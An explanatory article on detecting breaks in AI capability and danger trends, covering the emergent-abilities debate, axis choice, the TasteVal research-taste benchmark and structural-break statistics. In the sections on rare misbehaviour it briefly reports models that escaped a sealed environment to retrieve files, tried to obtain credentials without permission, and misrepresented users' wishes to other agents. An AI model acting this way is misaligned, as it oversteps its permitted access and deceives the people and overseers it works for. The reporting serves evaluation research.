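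Completion is closer to harm than the number of steps, but it is still a proxy. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated apparent jumps of this kind in smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

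Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the claimed jumps came from the scoring rule. They supposed that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, so that

probability of one correct token = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative. If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are correct, accuracy is roughly this probability raised to the power L. That is the 200-step calculation again, with tokens in place of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

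Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure can create an abrupt jump by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many corrections each one needed, performance improved smoothly. Small test sets had also hidden the weaker models' abilities. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time will, more often than not, fail every problem in a set of 100. With more problems, even the smallest GPT-3 scored above chance.

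Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing marks for multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice rule needs no chain of steps to create a jump, because it applies a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale and the test records only whether it has passed a fixed value. Suppose a model's probability for the right one of two answers rises from 49% to 51%. Its mark goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error, the basis of the Brier score, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

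Later experiments found jumps that remain across different measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Performance began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability given to the correct answer.

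*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into separate clusters, some better and some worse. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the error on each answer's worst token.

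This result matters especially for a series with one model per generation. Suppose the chance of landing in the better cluster rises steadily from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four generations. The average over many training runs would improve smoothly, but a developer with one run per generation would see each model either fail or succeed, and might mistake a lucky run for a break. Whether frontier models behave like these small ones is unknown, and testing this by repeating a frontier training run many times would be extremely expensive.

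Two surveys, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. A jump that appears only under an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence that the pace of improvement changed, but it can still be strong evidence of new danger, because an attacker may need the whole answer to be right.

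### Misbehaviour too rare to measure

Tests of harmful behaviour often produce no events. If a model misbehaves in 0 of 500 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, since a model with that rate would pass all 500 trials about 5% of the time. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 6,000 incidents.

Suppose the next model misbehaves in 4 of 500 trials. The change from none to four is weak evidence of a new problem, since Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.12. The next model would need six failures to bring p below the conventional 0.05. The evidence is weaker still if the trials are not independent. If the 500 trials are ten attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, zero failures rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

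A smooth rise can also look like a sudden start. If the true failure rate doubles each generation, from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, then 500 trials of each model should produce 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 failures on average. In 22% of cases, the first two models will have no failures, and the behaviour will seem to begin with a later model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an incident that shows how hard it is to compare models. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 retrieved files from outside its sealed environment. A single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. The partner then searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing. Without that search,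 the behaviour might have looked new. The partner ran Claude Opus 5 only after repairing the flaw in the environment, so the trials provide no evidence of whether that model would have done the same.

Anthropic considers some behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation. Monitoring real use provides far more observations, but the conditions change. Anthropic suspected that Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Mythos 5 to misrepresent a user's wishes when instructing other AI agents, but it could not rule out that changes in its own safeguards and instructions were the cause.

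Measures of very common misbehaviour are equally uninformative, because a rate already at 100% cannot rise if models get worse. When Anthropic gave models computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password, all its production models tried to obtain credentials every time. A stricter measure that counts only more serious violations can still rise, because Mythos 5.1 committed those in around 20% of attempts.

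### Tests that change between generations

Developers also replace tests, which can make scores jump even if the models haven't changed. In the same system card, Anthropic replaced its test of whether a model will help, over a long conversation, with covert influence campaigns. The new version has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and covers subtler requests, such as debugging code or sorting posts for a campaign. It also counts partial help as harmful. A model that behaves as before can therefore score worse, so joining the old scores to the new ones could produce a false break, as with METR's two task suites.

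When a test changes, running the new version on older models can show whether an apparent break came from the test. Suppose model A scored 95% on the old test and model B scores 80% on the new one. If A scores 78% on the new test, B is slightly better, and the apparent decline came entirely from the change of test. Anthropic did this for an evaluation in which an automated attacker tries to get around a model's cyber safeguards. After changing the tasks and upgrading the grader, it reran the evaluation on four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

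Even when a developer reruns old models, its choice of test cases can favour newer ones. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports results on a set of difficult conversations that it introduced because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. It built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. If two equally safe models each mishandle 5% of conversations, independently of each other, then on a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 95%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual gap would be smaller, but such a test can still make a new model look safer when it only fails on different conversations.

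## Release date, training compute or a capability index on the horizontal axis

Even with exact scores and a fixed measure of danger, a trend can be straight on one horizontal axis and broken on another. The reason is a simple identity:

rate per year = rate per unit of input × growth of the input per year

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, adds 10 points of capability. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.70 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so capability rises by 7 points a year. If growth speeds up to 25-fold a year, or 1.40 steps, capability rises by 14 points a year. The rate of progress doubles when capability is plotted against release date, but all the points lie on one straight line when it is plotted against the logarithm of compute.

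Models also improve because developers find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a version of the identity with both inputs:

growth of the time horizon = slope × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates are rates of change of logarithms. The slope is roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Efficiency gains act like extra compute, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations is equivalent to doubling compute. The table below adds efficiency to the first example, with 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and efficiency combined.

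| | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Points per year | Points per tenfold of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5x | 3x | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Compute speeds up | 25x | 3x | 18.8 | 13.4 |
| Algorithms speed up | 5x | 15x | 18.8 | 26.8 |

On a plot of capability against release date, faster growth in training compute looks identical to faster algorithmic progress. On a plot against training compute, faster algorithmic progress appears as a sharp acceleration, while faster compute growth appears as a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute takes less time and so coincides with less algorithmic progress.

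The right axis depends on the safety decision. A developer that needs eight months to build a better monitor must know how dangerous models will be in eight months, whatever drives the progress, so it should plot danger against date. A developer deciding whether to begin a large training run knows how much compute it will use, so if danger follows a straight line against compute, it can estimate the model's danger before the model exists. A regulator that requires extra tests above a certain general capability score needs to know how danger changes with that score. If the ability to attack networks used to double every five points and now doubles every two, the old threshold is too lenient, even if the ability's doubling time in months has not changed.

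### Release date

Release dates are easy to look up, but a developer has a capability before the public does. A constant lag between the end of training and release only moves the trend line to the right. A changing lag alters the line's slope until the lag settles. Suppose models inside the laboratories improve by one point a month and come out six months after training. If developers cut the lag to two months over a year, the public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve, or 16 points instead of 12. Afterwards the old rate returns, but released models stay four points above the old line.

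If laboratories cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it by four months, capability plotted against release date jumps to a higher level, although no laboratory has made faster progress. Anyone defending against released models has four months less to prepare, but a forecaster who mistakes the jump for a faster rate and extends it will be wrong. Longer safety reviews before release would have the opposite effect and look like a slowdown.

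Releases also come at uneven intervals. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro's record by 2.0 points after 23 days, a rate of 32 points a year. GPT-5.3 Codex set the next record 56 days later, adding 1.15 points, a rate of 7.5 points a year. Rates calculated between consecutive records mostly reflect the timing of releases and the size of errors in the scores.

A line fitted over a longer period averages out much of this, but gives more weight to periods with many releases. Seven of the 13 reasoning records fall in the last eight months of a 21-month series. An analyst can even out the weights by using only the best score at the end of each quarter, but this discards about half the points.

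### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

To separate compute from algorithms, an analyst must know how much capability compute buys by itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that sets out the method behind the ECI, used this equation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit of the natural log of compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

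Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained by one recipe at several sizes. Within such a family b is the same, so the slope of capability against log compute is k. The slope of a line through all the leading models would also include the effect of better algorithms, because compute and algorithms improved together. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then subtracted k × log(compute) from each model's capability to find its b, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, because the compute recorded for a distilled model doesn't include the compute used to train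 the other model.

A line fitted through the leading models would overstate how much capability rises with compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of compute in notable frontier training runs at about 4.5x a year since 2010. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.50, so compute adds 0.168 × 1.50 = 0.25 capability units a year. Adding the 0.30 from algorithms gives 0.55, the rate that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The two figures match partly because they obtained b by subtraction. Fitting a line through those models would attribute the whole 0.55 to compute and give a k of 0.37, more than twice the estimate from the families.

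The same numbers can be used to test whether compute caused the 2024 acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, compared with 130 and 150 on the ECI. One unit on the paper's scale is therefore about 24 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. Epoch AI's two lines rise by 6 points a year before the acceleration and 14 after it. Compute alone could account for the extra 8 points only if its growth had risen from 4.5x to about 33x a year.

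That is hard to believe, especially since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet scores 12 ECI points higher and came out only five months later. Even if the two models had used equal compute, the equation would require a 28-fold gain in efficiency in those five months. Most of the acceleration must therefore have come from something other than larger training runs. METR reached the same conclusion about the later acceleration in Anthropic's models.

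The split is much less certain than these figures suggest. The three families gave quite different results.

| Model family | k | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

The full range runs from 1x, meaning no algorithmic progress, to 50x. A low k implies that compute helps little, so algorithms account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

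This uncertainty about k doesn't affect the test for a trend break if compute grew at the same rate before and after. The term k × log(compute) then adds the same amount to the slope in both periods, so any change in slope must come from b. If compute growth also changed, the result depends heavily on k. In the opening example, compute growth rose from 5x to 25x a year and progress from 7 to 14 points a year. With the highest k in the table, the faster compute growth would explain slightly more than the whole increase in progress, and with the lowest only about two thirds.

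The equation also assumes that k stays constant. A new algorithm might work better at larger scales, which would raise k and make a break in the trend against compute look different for large and small models. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this in detail.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the straight-line assumption using time horizons for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the line levelled off near the top. Part of the levelling may have occurred because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model to make the best use of its compute. Correcting for this raised the share to 95%. The evidence is limited because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and had only two families.

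They also argue that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to experimental compute, so a company's total research compute would be a better axis than the compute of its final training run. If total compute grew half as fast, the model predicts that the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

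The choice of axis then greatly affects forecasts. The paper forecasts a horizon of one month in 2029 if the old trend against date continues, but in 2033 if it uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute, whose growth slows after about 2028. The paper's model does not allow for AI systems taking over enough research to speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

### Missing compute figures and uncounted compute

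An analyst who puts training compute on the horizontal axis will have very few points to plot. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled public records for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a time horizon published by METR. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no public compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have an estimate, but METR has not published a time horizon for any of them.

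The gaps are concentrated among recent closed models because developers became more secretive as models improved. The models with known compute are older or openly released, so a line through them describes a different group from the one in question. Costa fitted a line through the seven, but warns that it cannot separate the effect of compute from changes in algorithms, data, evaluation methods or the computing power used to answer questions. The sample was not a complete list of releases, so the exact proportions could change. The absence of recent closed models is more serious, because any break claimed for 2026 would have to show up in them.

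Even if compute figures were complete, analysts would need a common way to count compute. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model on text and 10 on reinforcement learning, then raises the reinforcement learning compute to 100 for its next model. Total compute grows from 110 to 200. If capability has been rising 10 points for each tenfold increase in total compute, the next model should gain 2.6 points. A gain of 8 points would put it far above that trend, but 8 points may be the normal gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. An analyst who plots total compute would therefore see a break that might not appear if they plotted the two amounts separately.

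Training compute also omits inference compute, which a model uses while answering. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments, ran Claude Opus 5 at three settings that control how long it reasons. On a scale where the best human expert scores 1, it scored 0.58 at the low setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. All three scores come from one trained model, so they would form a vertical line on a plot against training compute. If developers offer higher settings with each release and testers always choose the highest, part of a rising trend will come from longer reasoning rather than better training.

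### A capability index and the error it brings

Outsiders can measure a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for any model they can use, even if its training compute is secret. Plotting a danger against the ECI also removes any acceleration that the two share. If hacking ability and general capability both start improving twice as fast, hacking ability will stay on the same line against the index, so any break in that line is specific to hacking.

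A trend break against the capability index does little to confirm a break against release date, because newer models usually score higher on the index. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reduced the results of many benchmarks to a few underlying factors and found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. The correlation must be much stronger among models that set a new record on the index, since their scores rise with date by definition. Both axes put these models in the same order, so one unusual model can produce a break on both.

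The index is itself an estimate, and its errors bias the slope. Suppose an analyst plots a danger score against the ECI. The models furthest to the right are partly those whose index scores came out too high by luck. Their true capability is lower than it appears, and so is their danger score compared with that of models which really belong there. On the left the reverse happens, and the fitted line comes out too flat. If the errors are independent of everything else, the line keeps this share of its true slope:

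share kept = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Both quantities are standard deviations, and the spread refers to the models' true capabilities. Epoch AI's 90% intervals imply an error of about 1.0 ECI point for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5, so 1.5 is a reasonable middle value. With that error, a long segment of the trend with a spread of 6 points keeps 36/38.25, or 94%, of its slope, while a short segment with a spread of 2 points keeps 4/6.25, or 64%.

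A new segment therefore looks too flat just when analysts most want to judge it. If the true slope did not change, the new segment would look about a third flatter than the old one. If the true slope rose by half, the new segment's measured slope would be 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 times the old true slope, compared with 0.94 times for the old segment, so the acceleration would be almost invisible. Only errors that differ from model to model flatten the segment. An error that raises all recent scores equally shifts it sideways. On a date axis, unequal lags between training and release also flatten the segment, because they differ from model to model.

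Shared benchmarks bias the slope in the other direction. If the danger measure includes a benchmark that also feeds the index, a lucky result raises a model's score on both axes. In the short segment above, if danger did not depend on capability at all but its score contained exactly the same errors as the index, the fitted slope would be 2.25/6.25, and danger would seem to rise by 0.36 points for each point of capability. An analyst can avoid this by recalculating the index without the shared benchmarks.

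Revising a capability index can also put a false bend in the trend line. Costa estimates that METR's change of task suites turned each doubling of the time horizon into about 1.2 doublings. If an analyst put the time horizon on the horizontal axis and changed suites halfway, the later segment would stretch sideways and its slope would look about a sixth too shallow.

### TasteVal and the break of December 2025

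TasteVal (October 2026) reports a break against both release date and the ECI. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test sets the problem and measures the other two abilities. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports back. This keeps the model's programming skill out of the score.

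The eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, remain private so that developers cannot train on them. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall, and each model makes six attempts per task. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline for that task.

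The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the multiplier is based on how much processor time the expert needed to pass the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about 7% of o1's compute to match its result. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the expert is 1.

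Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when released. To find the most likely break, they tried every release that left at least three models on each side. The p-value in the table below is the probability of finding a break at least this strong if the trend had not changed.

| Measure and horizontal axis | Doubling before the break | Doubling after the break | p |
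|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by release date | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | under 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, by ECI | 15.7 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 8.8) | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier, by release date | 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8) | no separate rate | 0.12 |

The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5. Its trend breaks at GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, on both axes. The most likely break in the performance multiplier is at the same model, but the evidence is too weak to reject a single line.

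By the opening identity, about four fifths of the acceleration in research taste, on a logarithmic scale, is specific to taste, and the rest comes from faster growth in general capability. Before the break, taste took 15.7 ECI points and 14.0 months to double, so general capability was growing by about 13 points a year. Afterwards, taste took 4.6 points and 3.0 months to double, so general capability was growing by about 18 points a year. General capability thus grew about 1.4 times as fast as before, while taste grew 3.4 times as fast per ECI point. Multiplying these factors gives the 4.7-fold acceleration against date. The split is approximate because the fits on the two axes are separate.

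Some forecasts depend directly on how much taste improves per ECI point. The AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of AI research, used about 8 points per doubling of taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with 4.6, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone makes research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the new rate will last and that it also holds for abilities TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems.

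Error in the ECI cannot have created the break, because it flattens the later trend line more than the earlier one. The eight frontier models from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5 have ECI scores with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With an error of 1.5 points, their line keeps about 73% of its true slope, while the line through the six earlier models, whose scores are far more spread out, keeps 98%. The newest three models widen the range of scores in the later segment and reduce this bias, but the true change at GPT-5.2 was probably somewhat larger than the fitted one. TasteVal's tasks are new and private, so they cannot have contributed to the index.

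#### Whether the reference models caused the break

The way the scale is built is a more plausible explanation. Comparing models with the experts works only for models near the experts' level, because every model that finishes below the expert's first submission on a task gets the same multiplier on that task, however weak it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5. They compare each model with the reference closest in release date, and assign the experts the release date of Claude Opus 4.8.

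All results are put on one scale by estimating how much more efficient each reference is than the one before it, using models that can be measured against both. These conversion ratios vary up to ninefold between tasks. A wrong ratio would multiply the scores of all models on one side of a switch between references by the same factor, which could look like a trend break.

But the switches fall in early December 2024 and late June 2026, each halfway between the dates of two references, and the break falls between them. The ten models from o1 to Claude Opus 4.8 all have the experts as their reference, and the break comes after the fourth. A line through the published multipliers of the first four models gives a doubling time of about 13 months, and a line through the other six, from GPT-5.2 onwards, gives about four months. The slope therefore changes even without a switch, although both slopes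 are uncertain because they are fitted to so few points.

The switch in June 2026 could still exaggerate the new rate, because the five newest models come after it. If an error in the ratio made all five values 1.5 times too high, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 3.0 months to about 4.0. The ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about 3.5 for the doubling time to return to 14 months.

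In an appendix, Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the trend with every model compared directly with the experts, and again with a chain of comparisons running through every model. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in all their variants. At least 91% of the resampled data sets still showed a break in every variant except the one that left out the two newest models, where 82% did. The resampling keeps the references' own results fixed, so it does not account for luck in the experts' attempts. The choice of references may have changed the estimated rate a little, but it is unlikely to have caused the break.

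#### Why final performance shows no clear break

The shape of the experts' progress better explains why the two measures differ. Suppose an expert reaches 25% of the final score after 2 hours, 50% after 5 and 100% after 40. Three successive models use the full 40 hours and finish at 25%, 50% and 100%, doubling performance each time. Their compute multipliers are 2/40, 5/40 and 40/40, or 0.05, 0.125 and 1. The first doubling of performance multiplies the compute measure by 2.5 and the second by 8. Steady progress in results then looks like an acceleration in efficiency, because the last improvements took the expert far more time than the first.

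The published results fit this pattern. From o1 to GPT-5, final performance rose 2.4-fold while the compute multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.8, final performance rose by 44% while the compute multiplier tripled. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt short, removing the slow final hours, the doubling time after the break became longer.

The efficiency gain is real for a laboratory that wants expert-level results and has limited compute for experiments, since a model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's score in half the processor time. But it is weak evidence that the models' underlying ability began to improve faster in December 2025. When the researchers made feedback less clear by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 fell to 40% and 49% of their usual values, although neither drop was statistically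 significant. The gap between the two models stayed similar, at about eightfold with the scoring rule and ninefold without it.

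## Testing for a break at an unknown date

Jaffe and Sherburn found the December 2025 break in TasteVal by searching for the break date that best fitted the data. Most claimed breaks in AI trends are found this way, because analysts seldom know the date beforehand. But searching makes it easier to find a break where there is none, so the test must account for the search.

### Comparing one line with two

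Suppose ten models come out at equal intervals and receive these invented scores.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 27 |

An analyst first fits one straight line to the whole series by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The line rises by 3.12 points per model, and the sum is 24.8. The analyst then splits the series after the fifth model and fits a separate line to each half. These lines rise by 1.95 and 3.80 points per model, and their combined sum is 6.1.

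Two lines never fit worse than one, even when the scores contain no break, because they can always take the same level and slope. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, therefore compares the improvement per added coefficient with the error that remains per spare observation:

F = ((24.8 − 6.1) / 2) / (6.1 / 6) = 9.2

Fitting two lines to the ten observations takes four coefficients, two more than fitting one line, and leaves six degrees of freedom. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the probability of an F of at least 9.2 is 0.015. Because the second line adds two coefficients, this p-value equals (6.1/24.8)³, where the exponent is half the remaining degrees of freedom.

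The p-value of 0.015 is valid only if the analyst chose to test for a break at the fifth model before seeing the scores, for example because developers adopted a new training method then.

### Correcting for the search

An analyst without such a reason repeats the calculation for every date that leaves at least three models on each side, which gives five possible splits. Two models are too few because a line passes exactly through any two points and leaves no error to measure.

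| Split after model | Slope before | Slope after | Squared error | F | p if the date was fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.77 | 6.46 | 8.51 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 3.89 | 6.22 | 8.95 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 3.80 | 6.08 | 9.24 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.90 | 4.51 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 2.52 | 3.50 | 9.35 | 4.95 | 0.054 |

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all the candidate dates. The ordinary p-value is then too small, because the largest of five values has five chances to be high by luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, which gives an upper limit of 0.07 here. The five tests share all their data, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and the true p-value lies between 0.015 and 0.07.

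Bonferroni becomes far too strict when there are hundreds of candidate dates. Standard theory does not cover tests for a break at an unknown date, because the date has no meaning if there is no break. Robert Davies studied this problem and derived an upper limit for the p-value that depends on how much the test statistic changes as the date moves. If it hardly changes, the many tests are nearly equivalent to a single test. Donald Andrews later worked out how the largest statistic across the candidate dates behaves in large samples and published critical values, the thresholds it must exceed to count as significant.

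The search must also exclude both ends of the series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the observations because estimates near the ends are misleading. In a series of ten, the minimum of three models on each side of a break is already stricter than that. The test therefore cannot place a break between the eighth and ninth models, although a safety team would most like to know about the newest ones.

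#### More than one break

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks by choosing all the dates together to minimise the total squared error. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing for no breaks against any number of breaks up to a set limit, because a test for one break can miss two. For example, if AI progress sped up in 2024 and later returned to its old rate, the first and last parts of the series would have the same slope. Casini and Perron add that looking for breaks one at a time works in many other settings but can fail when the breaks are in a straight-line trend.

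Short series rarely have enough points to test for more than one break. Two breaks divide a series of ten points into three lines, which require estimating six coefficients and two break dates. That leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the size of the errors.

### Why large-sample critical values fail at ten points

Large-sample theory understates the p-value here even when the break date is fixed. For an F of 9.2, it gives 0.0001 instead of 0.015 because it treats the typical size of the errors as known. The analyst must estimate that size from six residual degrees of freedom, and F is too large when the estimate happens to be too small. Andrews's critical values also assume that the explanatory variables keep the same distribution over time, but release dates steadily increase.

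Much longer series have the same problem. Hansen tested for a break in an equation that forecasts US economic growth, using about 200 quarters of data, and obtained a p-value of 0.008 from Andrews's theory. A bootstrap raised it to 0.106. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, tests a similar but smaller equation with large-sample critical values alone. It reports a break significant at the 1% level, with the same best break date as Hansen's, the last quarter of 1980.

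For the ten invented scores, a bootstrap would work as follows:

1. Fit one line and record its errors.
2. Create an artificial series without a break by adding random errors of the same typical size to that line.
3. Search the same five dates in the artificial series and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least 9.24.

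The artificial series have ten points and go through the same search, so the result accounts for both the small sample and the choice of date. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always taking critical values from a bootstrap, even when large-sample values are available.

A bootstrap still depends on how the analyst generates the errors. Hansen's version requires errors that are unrelated across observations, but AI models built on a common base tend to score above or below the trend together. If the artificial series treat six variants of GPT-5 as six independent models, they will contain too few runs of high scores, and the p-value will be too small. Drawing one shared error for each model family would be more realistic, although with nine or ten families the analyst can only guess how large that error is.

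### How BIC and AICc penalise the second line

Many analyses of AI trends skip the significance test and compare the one-line and two-line fits with an information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. They choose the fit with the lower total. For n observations, the misfit is n × ln(squared error / n). In the ten-point example, it falls from 9.1 with one line to −5.0 with two, an improvement of 14.1.

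The criteria differ in how much they charge for that improvement. If p is the number of estimated quantities, the penalties are

BIC: p × ln(n)

AICc: 2p + 2p(p + 1) / (n − p − 1)

Fitting one line means estimating three quantities: its level, its slope and the typical size of the errors. Fitting two lines means estimating five, or six if the analyst also counts the break date.

| | Improvement in fit | Extra BIC penalty | Extra AICc penalty |
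|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines, date known | 14.1 | 4.6 | 15.0 |
| Two lines, date estimated | 14.1 | 6.9 | 30.0 |

Two lines therefore score better on BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, and one line scores better on AICc. BIC approximates which description is more probable given the data, but the approximation is good only in large samples. AICc estimates which description would better predict new data from the same process. Its first penalty term, 2p, comes from the older Akaike information criterion (AIC) and is needed because any curve fits the data used to choose it better than it will fit new data. The second term corrects for small samples. It is negligible with thousands of observations but grows very quickly as p approaches n.

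With ten data points, BIC accepts breaks too easily, while AICc can reject a real break because two lines fitted to so few points would predict badly. If an analyst reports only one of these criteria, the choice of criterion largely determines the result.

### Stating prior odds

A Bayesian analysis makes the assumptions explicit. The analyst states the odds of a break as judged before seeing the data, then multiplies them by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are with a break than without one.

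An analyst can approximate the Bayes factor from BIC. The two lines win by 7.2 points when the date counts as estimated, and exp(7.2/2) is about 36. But this approximation is poor at ten points. An exact calculation is possible with normally distributed errors and a common prior, Zellner's g-prior, set so that it carries as much information about the size of the change as one observation does. For a given date,

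Bayes factor = 11³ / (1 + 10 × squared error of two lines / squared error of one line)⁴

This gives 9.4 for a split after the fifth model and 2.1 for a split after the sixth. If we treat the five dates as equally likely beforehand, the average over them is about 6.

| Prior odds | Odds after seeing the data | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 to 1 for a break | 86% |
| 4 to 1 against a break | 1.5 to 1 for a break | 61% |
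| 20 to 1 against a break | 3 to 1 against a break | 24% |

With only ten scores, reasonable people can disagree about whether a break is likely. An analyst's prior odds of a break can include evidence that a Chow test doesn't use, such as a known change in training methods, as long as the analyst sets those odds without looking at the scores.

### How precisely the data identify the date

Even if the ten scores contain a break, its date is uncertain. By the same calculation, the splits after the third, fourth and fifth models have probabilities of 26%, 29% and 31%, so the most likely date is only slightly more likely than the two before it. Hansen suggests plotting the squared error against the candidate date. A sharp V indicates a strong single break, and a flat bottom indicates a weak break or none.

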